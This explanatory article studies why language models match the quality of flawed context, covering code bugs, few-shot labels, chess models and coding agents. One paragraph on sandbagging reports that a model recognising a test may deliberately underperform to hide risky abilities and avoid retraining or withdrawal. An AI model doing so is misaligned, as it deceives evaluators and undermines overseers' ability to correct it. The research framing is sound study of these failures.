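# Why language models match the quality of their context instead of doing their best

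## What does it mean for a model to match its context instead of doing its best?

A language model continues text, and the quality of what it writes depends partly on the quality of that text. Suppose a programmer has a file of functions for handling sales figures and asks a model to add one that sums the year's monthly totals. Every function already in the file has an off-by-one error: it loops over a list but stops one item early. The model writes a tidy function, laid out like the others, that adds up only January to November. When the programmer asks for the same function in an empty file, the same model adds up all twelve months.

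Quality-matching is when a model produces output whose quality follows that of its context, although it could do better and the user would want it to. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI had Codex, the company's coding agent (a model with tools for opening files, editing them and running programs), write every line of a product that grew to about a million lines. Lopopolo wrote that Codex "replicates patterns that already exist in the repository", including poor ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. This is one team's experience, and without figures for what Codex would have written in a cleaner repository, it is hard to tell copying from ordinary carelessness.

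### How a model uses what it reads

A model handles text as tokens, short strings such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, developers run it over existing text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again. The probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, …, y_T after a context c is therefore a product:

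P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(y_T | c, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Every factor in the formula is conditioned on the context, so a file full of off-by-one loops affects the probability of each token in the new function, from its name to the limit of its loop. The formula has no term for whether the code is correct.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, and a good continuation of a question may be more questions rather than an answer. Developers turn base models into assistants through post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of outputs that a human or automatic judge scores highly. The assistant still writes one token at a time based on the whole context, but it is now more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or graders preferred. A finding about a base model may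 therefore not hold for an assistant built from it.

The context is everything the model reads before it answers: instructions, examples, code, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. Models can pick up a task or a pattern from the context without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Users often take advantage of this by putting worked examples, called few-shot demonstrations, before the real question. For example, if a prompt contains three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and a fourth with no mark, the model will often mark the fourth in the same format. This works because the model follows the examples closely, so wrong marks on the first three reviews can also lead it to mark the fourth incorrectly.

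For code, researchers usually judge quality by running it. A unit test calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Twelve months of sales at 10 each should give 120, and the off-by-one version gives 110. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model's code passes all its tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced a much-used set of such tasks, HumanEval, with 164 hand-written problems and an average of 7.7 tests for each. Since a model picks its tokens partly at random, a single attempt is weak evidence. They drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c attempts that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

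pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the probability that all k chosen attempts fail. With k = 1, the expression in brackets is c/n. The choice of k affects any claim about what a model "can" do. The 2021 model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. A programmer who asks for a function normally gets one attempt from the model, so pass@1 is the natural measure of how much flawed context worsens the code a user gets.

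### A drop in the score and a copied error

Researchers measure quality-matching by comparing a model's scores on the same tasks with and without flawed material in its context. The score without it is called the clean-context baseline. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) define the effect they study in *Pigeonholing* in nearly the same way, as an undesirable gap in performance between answers to the prompt alone and answers to the prompt with added context. Their term is broader because it also covers a loss of variety after the model has read a correct example.

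"Without the flawed material" can mean with nothing in its place or with good material in its place. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested both. They had agents built on three 2026 models write a web application in a folder that contained insecure applications, secure versions of the same applications, or no applications. The agents wrote safer code in the folder with secure applications than in the empty one, so the gap between code written with and without the insecure applications is wider when the baseline is the secure folder. Two studies may therefore report different gaps only because they used different baselines.

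Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks twice, once with clean code in the context and once with code that contains off-by-one errors.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Clean context | Flawed context |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 80 | 55 |
| Failed with an off-by-one error | 3 | 18 |
| Failed in another way | 17 | 27 |

The score falls by 25 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 6 points. But the score could fall just as far if the model had copied nothing from the flawed file. The file's comments might contradict its code, so that the model loses track of the request. Or the model might write a correct function that fails because it calls a broken one already in the file.

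The 18 failures that repeat the flaw are better evidence. A confused model should make varied errors, such as misnaming a variable or omitting a return value, and has no particular reason to stop its loops one item early. But 18 overstates the copying, because models also make off-by-one errors when the context contains none. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that when seven models, including GPT-4, completed bug-prone code, 44.44% of the bugs they produced were identical to bugs from the code's own history. Such repeats may come from the training data rather than the prompt. We therefore need to subtract the failures that show the same flaw when the context is clean. In the invented example there are 3, which leaves 15 of the 25 extra failures to attribute to the code in the context. The other ten are ambiguous. Some may come from confusion, and some from a looser form of quality-matching,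 in which the model follows careless code with more careless code but doesn't repeat the specific flaw.

Some experimental designs provide the second baseline without an extra measurement. Nam and colleagues gave seven small open-weight models, with 2 to 9 billion weights each, graduate-level science questions with four options, and planted a randomly chosen wrong option in the context. There are three wrong options, so a model that ignored the planted one would still choose it in a third of its errors. When the context contained ten earlier turns in which the assistant appeared to give the planted answer, that answer made up between 75% and 99% of each model's errors. When the user suggested it once, it made up between 35% and 89%. The 35% was for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, and is so close to a third that the model's repeated errors are hardly evidence of copying, regardless of any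 change in its accuracy.

Sun and colleagues separated copying from confusion in another way. They surrounded the task with applications whose security holes were of types that did not apply to the requested program. If bad code confused the agents in general, these applications should also have made the new code worse. They made only small and inconsistent differences, whereas holes of a type that did apply made the new code less secure for all three agents. The surrounding applications were also independent of the new one, so the agents had no need to call the faulty code. In a companion experiment on real C projects, the agents filled in a missing piece of a program while similar code elsewhere either had or lacked a bounds check, a line that stops a program from reaching past the end of a block of memory. In one such task, which closely resembles the example of the sales file with December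 missing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included or omitted the check according to what the similar code did.

### Conventions, confusion and sandbagging

Much of what a model takes from its context is welcome. If every function in a file has a name like get_total and returns nothing on bad input, a new function should do the same. In prose, too, models are known to adapt to a user's style, as Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) note in *Lost in Translation*, and someone who writes in short, plain sentences may well want an answer at that reading level. Matching is unwelcome when it produces a version the user would reject after seeing both side by side. Nobody would choose a function that leaves December out of the annual total. A learner of English who asks for a job application may prefer simple words, but would hardly prefer a weaker case for getting the job. Zhou and colleagues accordingly score a response's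 fluency separately from how well it meets the request.

In a real project, it can be hard to tell a convention from an error. Code that stops one item before the end of a sales file looks wrong, but it is correct if the last row holds a grand total, and any newcomer has to learn that convention. Experiments avoid this problem by using tasks whose specification and tests define what is correct. Programmers don't have that protection, and asking a model to follow a project's conventions can also lead it to copy the project's errors. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the existing structure and code style, the agents copied more of the security holes in the neighbouring code, but also more of its safeguards.

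Unclear input can also lower the quality of an answer. "Sum the figures" may refer to this year or to every year on record, and a model that guesses wrong is not matching the quality of its context. A clearer request fixes the problem. In worse cases, called robustness failures, unusual input such as a file full of garbled characters disrupts the model so badly that it cannot do better in that context. In quality-matching, the request is clear and the model could still give the better answer. The clean-context baseline is evidence that it could, but not quite proof, because it records what the model does in a different context. This doubt matters for whether the behaviour counts as misalignment.

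Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, also leaves a model below its best, but for a different reason. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, a model that recognises a test may underperform to hide risky abilities, for instance in biology or hacking, where a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. Signs of a test trigger sandbagging, whereas flawed material triggers quality-matching, so the sales function loses December whether or not anyone is running an evaluation. An experimenter can tell the two apart by replacing the buggy functions with correct ones and leaving every sign of a test in place. A quality-matching model's score recovers, while a sandbagging model's should stay low.

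### Five kinds of flawed context

Researchers have looked for quality-matching in several settings, which differ in what is wrong with the context and who put it there.

- **Code:** the file or repository around the task contains bugs or security holes, or the prompt opens with buggy solutions to other problems, as in an experiment that Chen and colleagues ran on the 2021 Codex.
- **Labelled examples:** the few-shot demonstrations pair their inputs with wrong answers.
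- **Earlier failed attempts:** the conversation already contains wrong answers from the model itself, or text that the experimenters present as such.
- **User mistakes:** the user proposes a wrong answer or builds the request on a false premise, and here quality-matching overlaps with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or deferring to the user at the expense of accuracy.
- **Writing style:** the prompt asks for a sound piece of writing but is itself clumsy, thin or badly organised.

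## Why would learning to predict text teach a model to match quality?

Mistakes tend to cluster by author. A programmer who has put bugs in three functions is more likely than most to put one in the fourth. A model trained on people's text therefore makes better predictions if it expects more bugs after seeing some. The author-inference account of quality-matching starts from this point. It holds that a model estimates from the context what kind of author wrote it, and continues as that author would. As a formula:

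P(next | context) = Σ over authors a of P(a | context) × P(next | a, context)

An "author" is a type of writer, such as a careless programmer, rather than a particular person. P(a | context) is the probability that this type of writer produced the context, and P(next | a, context) is the probability that such a writer would continue it in a given way. The model only has to end up with roughly the probabilities that the sum would give. It doesn't need to contain a list of authors or calculate the sum.

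### Two kinds of programmer

Suppose careful programmers wrote 70% of the files in the training data and put a bug in 5% of their functions. Careless programmers wrote the other 30% and put a bug in 40% of theirs. With no code to go on, the predicted bug rate is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 15.5%. If the file opens with a buggy function, Bayes' rule gives a new probability that its author is careless:

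P(careless | one bug) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 77%

The predicted bug rate for the next function is then 0.77 × 0.40 + 0.23 × 0.05, or about 32%.

| Functions already in the file | Probability that the author is careless | Predicted bug rate for the next function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15.5% |
| One buggy | 77% | 32% |
| Three buggy | over 99% | 40% |
| Three clean | 10% | 8% |

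A model doing its best would stay at 5% or below in every row, because it can write what the careful programmer writes. The predicting model's ability is the same in every row, and only its estimate of the author changes. A buggy function shifts that estimate more than a clean one does. Each buggy function multiplies the odds that the author is careless by 8 (0.40 / 0.05), while each clean one multiplies them by only 0.63 (0.60 / 0.95), so it takes five clean functions to outweigh a buggy one.

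Training pushes the model towards these estimates by penalising each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. In this invented data, the function after three buggy ones has a bug about 40% of the time. A model that predicts 40% gets an average penalty of 0.67, while one that always predicts 5% gets 1.23. The bugs reach the user because the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If it could compare a clean and a buggy version of the whole function and always choose the likelier one, it would write the clean version even here, since 40% is less than half.

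### Where the idea comes from

The mixture formula comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021), which treats a model's output as a mixture over hidden "concepts", each of which shapes a whole document. In the paper's example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The paper's explanation is that the two finished sentences make one concept, a short biography that gives a name and then a nationality, much more probable than the alternatives.

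They proved a version of this for artificial text in which every concept is a simple random process. As the number of examples in the prompt grows, a model that has learned the training text perfectly makes the best possible predictions. The proof assumes that the training data includes the right concept and that each example carries enough information about it to outweigh the oddity of the prompt. The prompt is odd because ordinary documents don't string unrelated examples together. The concepts are topics and formats rather than levels of skill, so the proof supports the general form of the account but doesn't show whether a model infers carelessness the way it infers nationality.

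Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied the idea to authors by inventing an encyclopedia with three types of contributor. Type A believed one set of statements, type B believed another, and type O believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average over A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. So although it was trained only to predict text, the network had learned to estimate the author's type and used that estimate when it wrote.

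Andreas cited evidence from real language models, an experiment by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans that used questions people often answer wrongly on the internet. With a standard prompt, about 38% of the models' answers were true. That rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought about them carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither of these prompts contained information about the questions, so the models could not have copied the answers. The models dated from 2022 or earlier, before most of today's post-training.

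### How closely do real models follow the formula?

If a model follows the formula exactly, its own output should not change its predictions on average. In the worked example, the model has a 15.5% chance of writing a buggy function, which raises the predicted chance that the next one is buggy to 32.1%, and an 84.5% chance of writing a clean one, which lowers it to 12.5%. The average is still 15.5%, because the model has learned nothing new about the author. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this property, using simple artificial data. It held when the models generated a few data points, but their predictions drifted over longer runs. The formula is therefore at best an approximation for these models.

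A looser version fits better. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave three open-weight assistants of 7 to 9 billion weights up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions in character, for instance as a narcissist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same character. Their formula for the log odds after N examples is

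log odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

where b is the starting value and γ is the weight of the first example. With α = 0, every example counts equally, as every bug does in the worked example. The data called for a larger α, which means that later examples count for less. If α were 0.5, say, four buggy functions would shift the log odds only twice as far as one. With fitted values, and a further term described below, the formula's predictions for Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.98 with behaviour that they had held back from the fitting. But they fitted it to averages over many prompts, and to a choice between only two answers, which is far simpler than writing a function.

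Post-training also complicates this account. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, a helpful Assistant. In the worked example, this is like raising the initial share of careful authors. Raising it from 70% to 99% lowers the predicted bug rate after one buggy function from 32% to 8%, but after three buggy functions the rate reaches 34%. A strong default therefore delays quality-matching without preventing it. An assistant could avoid the problem by treating the existing code as someone else's work, since a user's bugs are no evidence that the Assistant is careless. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour persona selection explains. They attribute some errors, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the limits of the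 underlying model rather than to the character it simulates.

It is also unclear how broad the author types are. If models recognise carelessness in general, one kind of mistake in the context should lead to other kinds in the output. The conspiracy-theory prompt had this effect, but in Sun and colleagues' tests, irrelevant types of security hole barely affected the coding agents' code. The agents may have distinguished narrower types, such as an author who leaves out bounds checks. Or they may have copied nearby code without estimating anything about its author, much as some attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) copy false labels from earlier examples.

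### A chess model that plays down to its opening

Chess is a cleaner test than code or prose, because players have ratings and a chess engine can judge their moves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on the written records of 16 million online games. The models learned only to predict the next character, without being told the rules, the players' ratings or the aim of winning. Even so, 99.8% of the larger model's moves were legal.

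Karvonen then tested whether the models had learned to estimate skill. He trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probe had to distinguish weaker players, with Elo ratings below 1550, from stronger ones, rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model, against 69.3% on a copy with random weights. The model can infer players' skill from their moves even if the game record doesn't state it.

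To see whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen had the models play Stockfish, a chess engine, at its weakest setting (a rating of about 1300). Some games started normally and others after 20 random moves. He also computed a skill vector by averaging the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding this vector to the activations during play should make the model continue as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Each win rate in the table comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counted as half a win.

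| Model and starting position | No vector | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After the random moves, the 16-layer model's win rate fell by 53 points. Quality-matching explains only part of this drop, because random moves can also leave a player in a lost position or produce boards that the model may misread because they are unlike those in its training games. The effect of the vector is better evidence, since the positions are just as strange with it as without it. Adding the vector multiplied the 16-layer model's win rate by 2.6 and recovered half of the lost points, so the model could play considerably better from these positions than it did by default.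 The result slightly overstates the method's benefit because Karvonen reported the best of several settings for the vector, although a range of settings worked.

In normal games the vector added only 3 to 5 points. The author-inference account predicts this, because a normal opening gives the model no reason to expect bad play. Another possible reason, Karvonen suggests, is that the model had little room to improve because the average player in the training data, rated 1690, was already stronger than it was. He also ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classed 99.4% of them as low-skill. The probe was trained on human games, so its classifications of these games are less reliable than its usual accuracy suggests, but the result fits the vector's effect.

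In the mixture, adding the vector is like changing the initial share of skilled authors. Bigelow and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. When they added a vector for a personality to the activations, the log odds rose by roughly the same amount whatever the context, and the model needed fewer examples to take on that personality. Their full formula adds a term, a × m, where m is the strength of the vector and a is its effect per unit. The formula stopped working when they made the vector too strong, and in at least one other model, Phi-4-mini, the vectors had no clear effect.

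### What happens inside a model that imitates a weak player?

Karvonen's experiment is about how a model estimates the author, P(a | context). A newer study looks at how a model then imitates that author. A model that plays like a beginner might fail to detect that its queen is under attack, or it might detect the attack and leave the queen there because a beginner would.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, investigated this with Maia-2, a model that predicts human chess moves from a position and both players' ratings, which are grouped into 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and switches to the best move as the rating rises. They then trained linear probes to detect 172 chess concepts in its activations, including threats to particular pieces. The probes averaged about 96%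 accuracy, and for a typical concept accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 bands. A probe trained at one rating also worked at the others. When Maia-2 left a threatened piece undefended at a low rating, the threat could still be detected in its activations.

However, a probe can detect information that the model cannot use. So Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's output layer, which turns activations into moves. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the output layer only on activations from the highest rating, it still reached 80.0% at the lowest ratings. The simulated beginner's activations must therefore have contained nearly everything needed to find the better move.

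These figures come from positions the researchers chose because Maia-2 finds the best move in them at high ratings, so they overstate how much a simulated beginner could improve in ordinary games. A layer retrained on one concept also usually did worse than the original on positions that depended on other concepts. But Jiao and colleagues got a smaller gain without retraining, by strengthening the activations linked to the relevant concept. The share of best moves in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random activations.

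Like both chess systems, language models learn from the work of people with very different levels of skill. Karvonen's result shows that prediction alone can teach a model to estimate skill from the context and play accordingly. Maia-2 isn't evidence of this, because its developers supply the rating and trained it to reproduce the mistakes of players at that level. It is closer to a language model whose training text carries quality tags. Jiao and colleagues make clear that their results don't establish the same mechanism in language models. But in language models too, a poor answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge for a better one.

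The chess results are harder to apply to writing or code because authors have no single rating. The same programmer may write efficient loops and insecure login pages. In language models, the closest parallel to the chess skill vector may be the direction that *The Assistant Axis* describes, which tracks how strongly a model is in its default Assistant mode. Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant end makes the model more likely to identify as something else. However, this direction concerns the model's identity and conduct, and a helpful assistant may still write buggy code.

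### Does it help to ask for an expert?

If models imitate an inferred author, users should be able to get better answers by describing a more expert one. This is why many prompts begin with a line such as "You are an expert in mathematics". Recent studies have conflicting results on whether this improves accuracy.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested expert roles on nine open-weight models and 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the kind of role, accuracy improved or showed no significant change on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best. When the role named a moderately specific field, it improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. Gemma 2 27B, given very specific roles, got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Giving the model an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower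 accuracy by almost 30 points, which is hard to explain if the model is sensibly estimating an author's skill.

Expert roles did more harm in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026). Accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. The roles improved the tone and format of written answers, so a user might well mistake better presentation for a better answer. Roles from any field raised scores for reasoning, coding and science in two of the six models, both of which had learned from a reasoning model's output, so the named expertise can't have been the cause.

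*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models up to GPT-4.1 and reports the largest gains. With a role, Gemma 3 12B went from 23% to 67% on a set of algebra questions. But each question had five options, so 23% is close to the 20% expected from guessing. The same model scored about 86% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with or without a role. The scoring program took the earliest token that could count as an answer, so much of the jump may come from the model laying out its response differently. On GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, expert roles made almost no difference to most of the models. GPT-4.1 scored 86.8% without a role and 85.8% with one.

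None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, and Khan and colleagues deliberately left out models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. In the models they did test, assigning an expert role doesn't reliably make answers more accurate. This is only weak evidence against author inference, because post-training may already have made a competent author the default, just as the skill vector added little after a normal opening. A stricter test would put the expert role before a file full of bugs, where the model's estimate of the author's skill is low and the role could raise it.

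## Does buggy code in the prompt lead to buggier code?

Chen and colleagues tested this in 2021 with Codex, a family of GPT models they had further trained on Python code from GitHub. These were base models, unlike the agent now called Codex. Chen and colleagues expected them to follow confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, even when they could write something better.

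The researchers took the first 30 HumanEval problems in alphabetical order and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each. The models then attempted 158 problems under three conditions. In the first, the prompt showed three problems from this set with correct solutions, followed by the description of a new problem. In the second, the three solutions contained the subtle bugs. In the third, the prompt had no solved problems. The prompt never included a solution to the problem being attempted.

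The bugs were common in real code, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. The buggy programs compiled and often ran without an error message, but gave a wrong answer. One is supposed to list the planets whose orbits lie between those of two given planets. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it handles only the case where the first planet is closer to the Sun. Unusual bugs could have lowered the scores simply because the models had rarely seen anything like them.

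Codex wrote worse code when the solutions in its prompt were buggy than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. It also did worse with no solved problems in the prompt than with correctly solved ones. Chen and colleagues plotted these pass rates but didn't give the numbers in the text, so the experiment is good evidence for the direction of each effect but not for its exact size.

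The gap may grow with model size partly because larger models solve more problems to begin with. On HumanEval, a Codex model with 300 million weights solved 13.2% of the problems and one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. If buggy examples made each model fail a third of the problems it would otherwise solve, the gap would be about 4 points for the small model and 10 for the large one, although both would be equally sensitive to the bugs. Chen and colleagues most wanted to know whether the problem would fade as models improved, and even in this case it wouldn't.

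Some prompts also included a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs. This helped a little, but Codex still did worse than it did after reading correct code. The paper reports only pass rates, so it is unclear how often Codex repeated a bug it had just read and how often it made a different mistake. The bugs came from unrelated problems, so many of the extra failures were probably new mistakes that matched the general carelessness of the code in the prompt.

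### Three ways for a bug to reach new code

In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in other functions, so nothing prevented the model from writing a correct function. People often cite two other kinds of experiment as evidence for the same effect. In one, the bug is inside the function that the model has to finish. In the other, the prompt contains no known bug, but the code that originally followed it had one, and the model may remember that code from training.

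A bug in an unfinished function can defeat a model that imitates nobody. Suppose a programmer has written this much and asks for the rest:

```python
def annual_total(monthly):
    """Return the sum of all twelve monthly figures."""
    total = 0
    for amount in monthly[:-1]:
        total += amount
```

The `[:-1]` drops the last item from the list, which is December. The obvious next line is `return total`, which would be correct if the loop were. A model that writes the most sensible next line therefore completes a buggy function without imitating careless code. It could correct the result with `return total + monthly[-1]`, but hardly any programmer would write that. The proper fix is to change the loop, which a tool that only adds text at the cursor can't do.

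### A bug inside the unfinished function

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built two sets of tasks like this for *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. For buggy-HumanEval, they replaced one operator in a correct solution with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus, and cut the solution off somewhere after the change. For buggy-FixEval, they used real mistakes from people who had submitted a wrong solution to a contest problem and later a correct one. The table gives the pass@1 of CodeGen-2B-mono, an open-weight code model with 2 billion parameters.

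| What the model had to work with | buggy-HumanEval | buggy-FixEval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct partial code | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| Partial code with a bug | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Buggy code deleted before completion | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Suspicious line rewritten before completion | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| Finished program repaired afterwards | 23.6% | 4.7% |

A single wrong operator reduced the model's successes by 94%. The three other models in the main comparison did no better, with pass rates between 0.5% and 1.0% on the same tasks.

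Much of this drop follows from how the tasks work. Dinh and colleagues kept only those bugs that made the original ending fail, so a model that wrote the original ending was bound to fail. CodeGen often did something close to that. In about 90% of the task instances with failures, its common completions were the same with or without the bug. The bug hardly changed what the model wrote, which is almost the reverse of quality-matching. The third row of the table gives a more telling comparison, since the model did better with no partial code than with a buggy start. A programmer who knew about the bug would have done better to delete the partial code.

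Dinh and colleagues tried two other remedies. One looked for the line whose tokens were most improbable compared with those a model would have predicted, and had a second model rewrite it. The other let CodeGen finish the program and then passed the result to a program-repair model. Both worked fairly well on swapped operators, which are among the errors the repair model was designed to fix. On people's real mistakes, deleting the draft worked best but still recovered little of the loss. The remedies could also make good drafts worse. When the partial code had no bug, repairing the finished program reduced the pass rate on buggy-HumanEval from 54.9% to 27.7%.

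These were small models that could only continue the text. A current coding agent can go back and edit the faulty loop, so this particular problem matters less than it did in 2023.

### Old code left in comments

Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores. A bug in a comment can't break the new code the way a faulty loop can, so if the new code has the same bug, the model has written it again.

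Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, used CodeQL, a program that scans code for known types of defect, to find 1,000 flawed passages in Python files. They cut out each passage and pasted it back nearby as a comment. Then they had two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, fill the gap, testing each with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the comment, the original defect reappeared in 39% to 59% of the files, depending on the assistant and model. With the comment, this rose to 48% to 72% on average. Harmless commented-out code of the same length consistently led to fewer defects than the flawed code did, so the extra comment alone doesn't explain the increase.

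Defects still increased when Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of the comment, so the assistants weren't just copying it word for word. Putting "Vulnerable" tags around the comment made little difference. Telling the assistants not to refer to the commented-out code removed at most 22% of the defects. The instruction to Codex had a similarly weak effect.

These figures probably overstate the influence of an ordinary bug elsewhere in a file. The comment held the code that was missing, so a reasonable reader might take it for the previous version and restore it. The result also depended on the coding assistant. In Copilot, a comment below the gap raised defects by 44% to 58%, compared with about 5% to 13% for one above it. Cursor showed no such pattern with the same two models.

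### Bugs remembered from training

Even without the comment, the defect reappeared in at least 39% of the files. One possible reason is that the models had seen the flawed code in training. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* examines this possibility with 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. The models read each file up to the line before the bug and wrote the next line. The researchers compared that line with the buggy line and its later fix.

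GPT-4o wrote the exact buggy line in 152 cases and the exact corrected line in 151. Of its lines that were closer to the bug than to the correction, 83% were exact copies of the bug, compared with only 15% for Gemma 7B. The study reports an overall figure of 44.44%, but pooling its counts gives about 40%.

The bug wasn't in the prompt, so a model is very unlikely to have copied it from there. A likely explanation for GPT-4o is that it remembered the code from training, because the old and corrected versions of these projects had been public for years. A second collection, with bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, was less likely to be in the training data. On these bugs, exact copies made up only about 21% of GPT-4o's buggy lines. It also reproduced the corrected line exactly in 11% of cases, down from 28%. Both changes fit the memory explanation, although the two collections may differ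 in other ways.

However, a model can reproduce some bugs exactly without having memorized them. In one case, a programmer had to read one shape from `p1` and another from `p2` but used `p1` both times. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake, which a model could easily make in a file it had never seen. The buggy lines may also be harder than most to write correctly, since people got them wrong. GPT-4 produced the exact correct line in 12% of these cases but in 30% of comparable cases where there had been no bug.

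Neither remembered bugs nor hard lines are quality-matching, but without a clean-context baseline both can look like it.

### When the same error appears twice

Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, looked for repeated errors on a much larger scale. They removed the bodies of 100,000 functions from GitHub and had CodeGen models write ten new versions of each, using only the part of the file above the missing body. They then used a program called Pyflakes to check the code for simple errors without running it. The table shows how often the 2-billion-weight model made each type of error. The rates in the third column were calculated from the published rates and ratios.

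| Error | Rate if the context had the same type | Rate if it did not | Ratio | Share of these errors with the same type in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name used but never defined | 26.3% | 3.4% | 7.8 | 26% |
| Variable defined but never used | 14.1% | 1.7% | 8.5 | 9% |
| Text template with nothing to fill in | 20.6% | 0.10% | 216 | 35% |
| Definition replaced before use | 2.4% | 0.12% | 21 | 22% |
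| Local variable used before it has a value | 7.0% | 0.06% | 109 | 1% |

An error was about 8 to 200 times more likely when the context already contained one of the same type. The ratios were largest for errors that were otherwise very rare. For every type, most errors occurred without a matching error in the context, so a team that cleaned up its code completely could still see most of these mistakes. Using a local variable too early was 109 times more likely when the context contained the same error, but 99% of cases occurred when it didn't.

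Ding and colleagues suggest in-context learning as a possible cause of the repeated errors. But they didn't add or remove any errors, and files that contain an error differ from other files in many ways. A file with a hundred text templates is more likely to include a faulty one than a file with two. A function that a model writes for that file will probably use more templates too, which gives the model more chances to get one wrong. Errors in the file and in the function would then occur together even if the first had no influence on the second.

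Undefined names have a similar problem. Some programmers put their helper functions at the bottom of the file. Ding and colleagues cut off everything below the function in question, so Pyflakes would report a call to such a helper as an undefined name, both in the existing code and in the new code. An experiment avoids these problems by changing only the error in the file.

### Coding agents in whole repositories

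Sun and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on coding agents in November 2026, using 96 web-application tasks. On average, the share of working and secure programs was 3.4 percentage points lower when the folder contained insecure applications than when it was empty, and 4.4 points higher when it contained secure ones. The total difference of 7.8 points is modest, but nobody had told the agents to look at the other applications.

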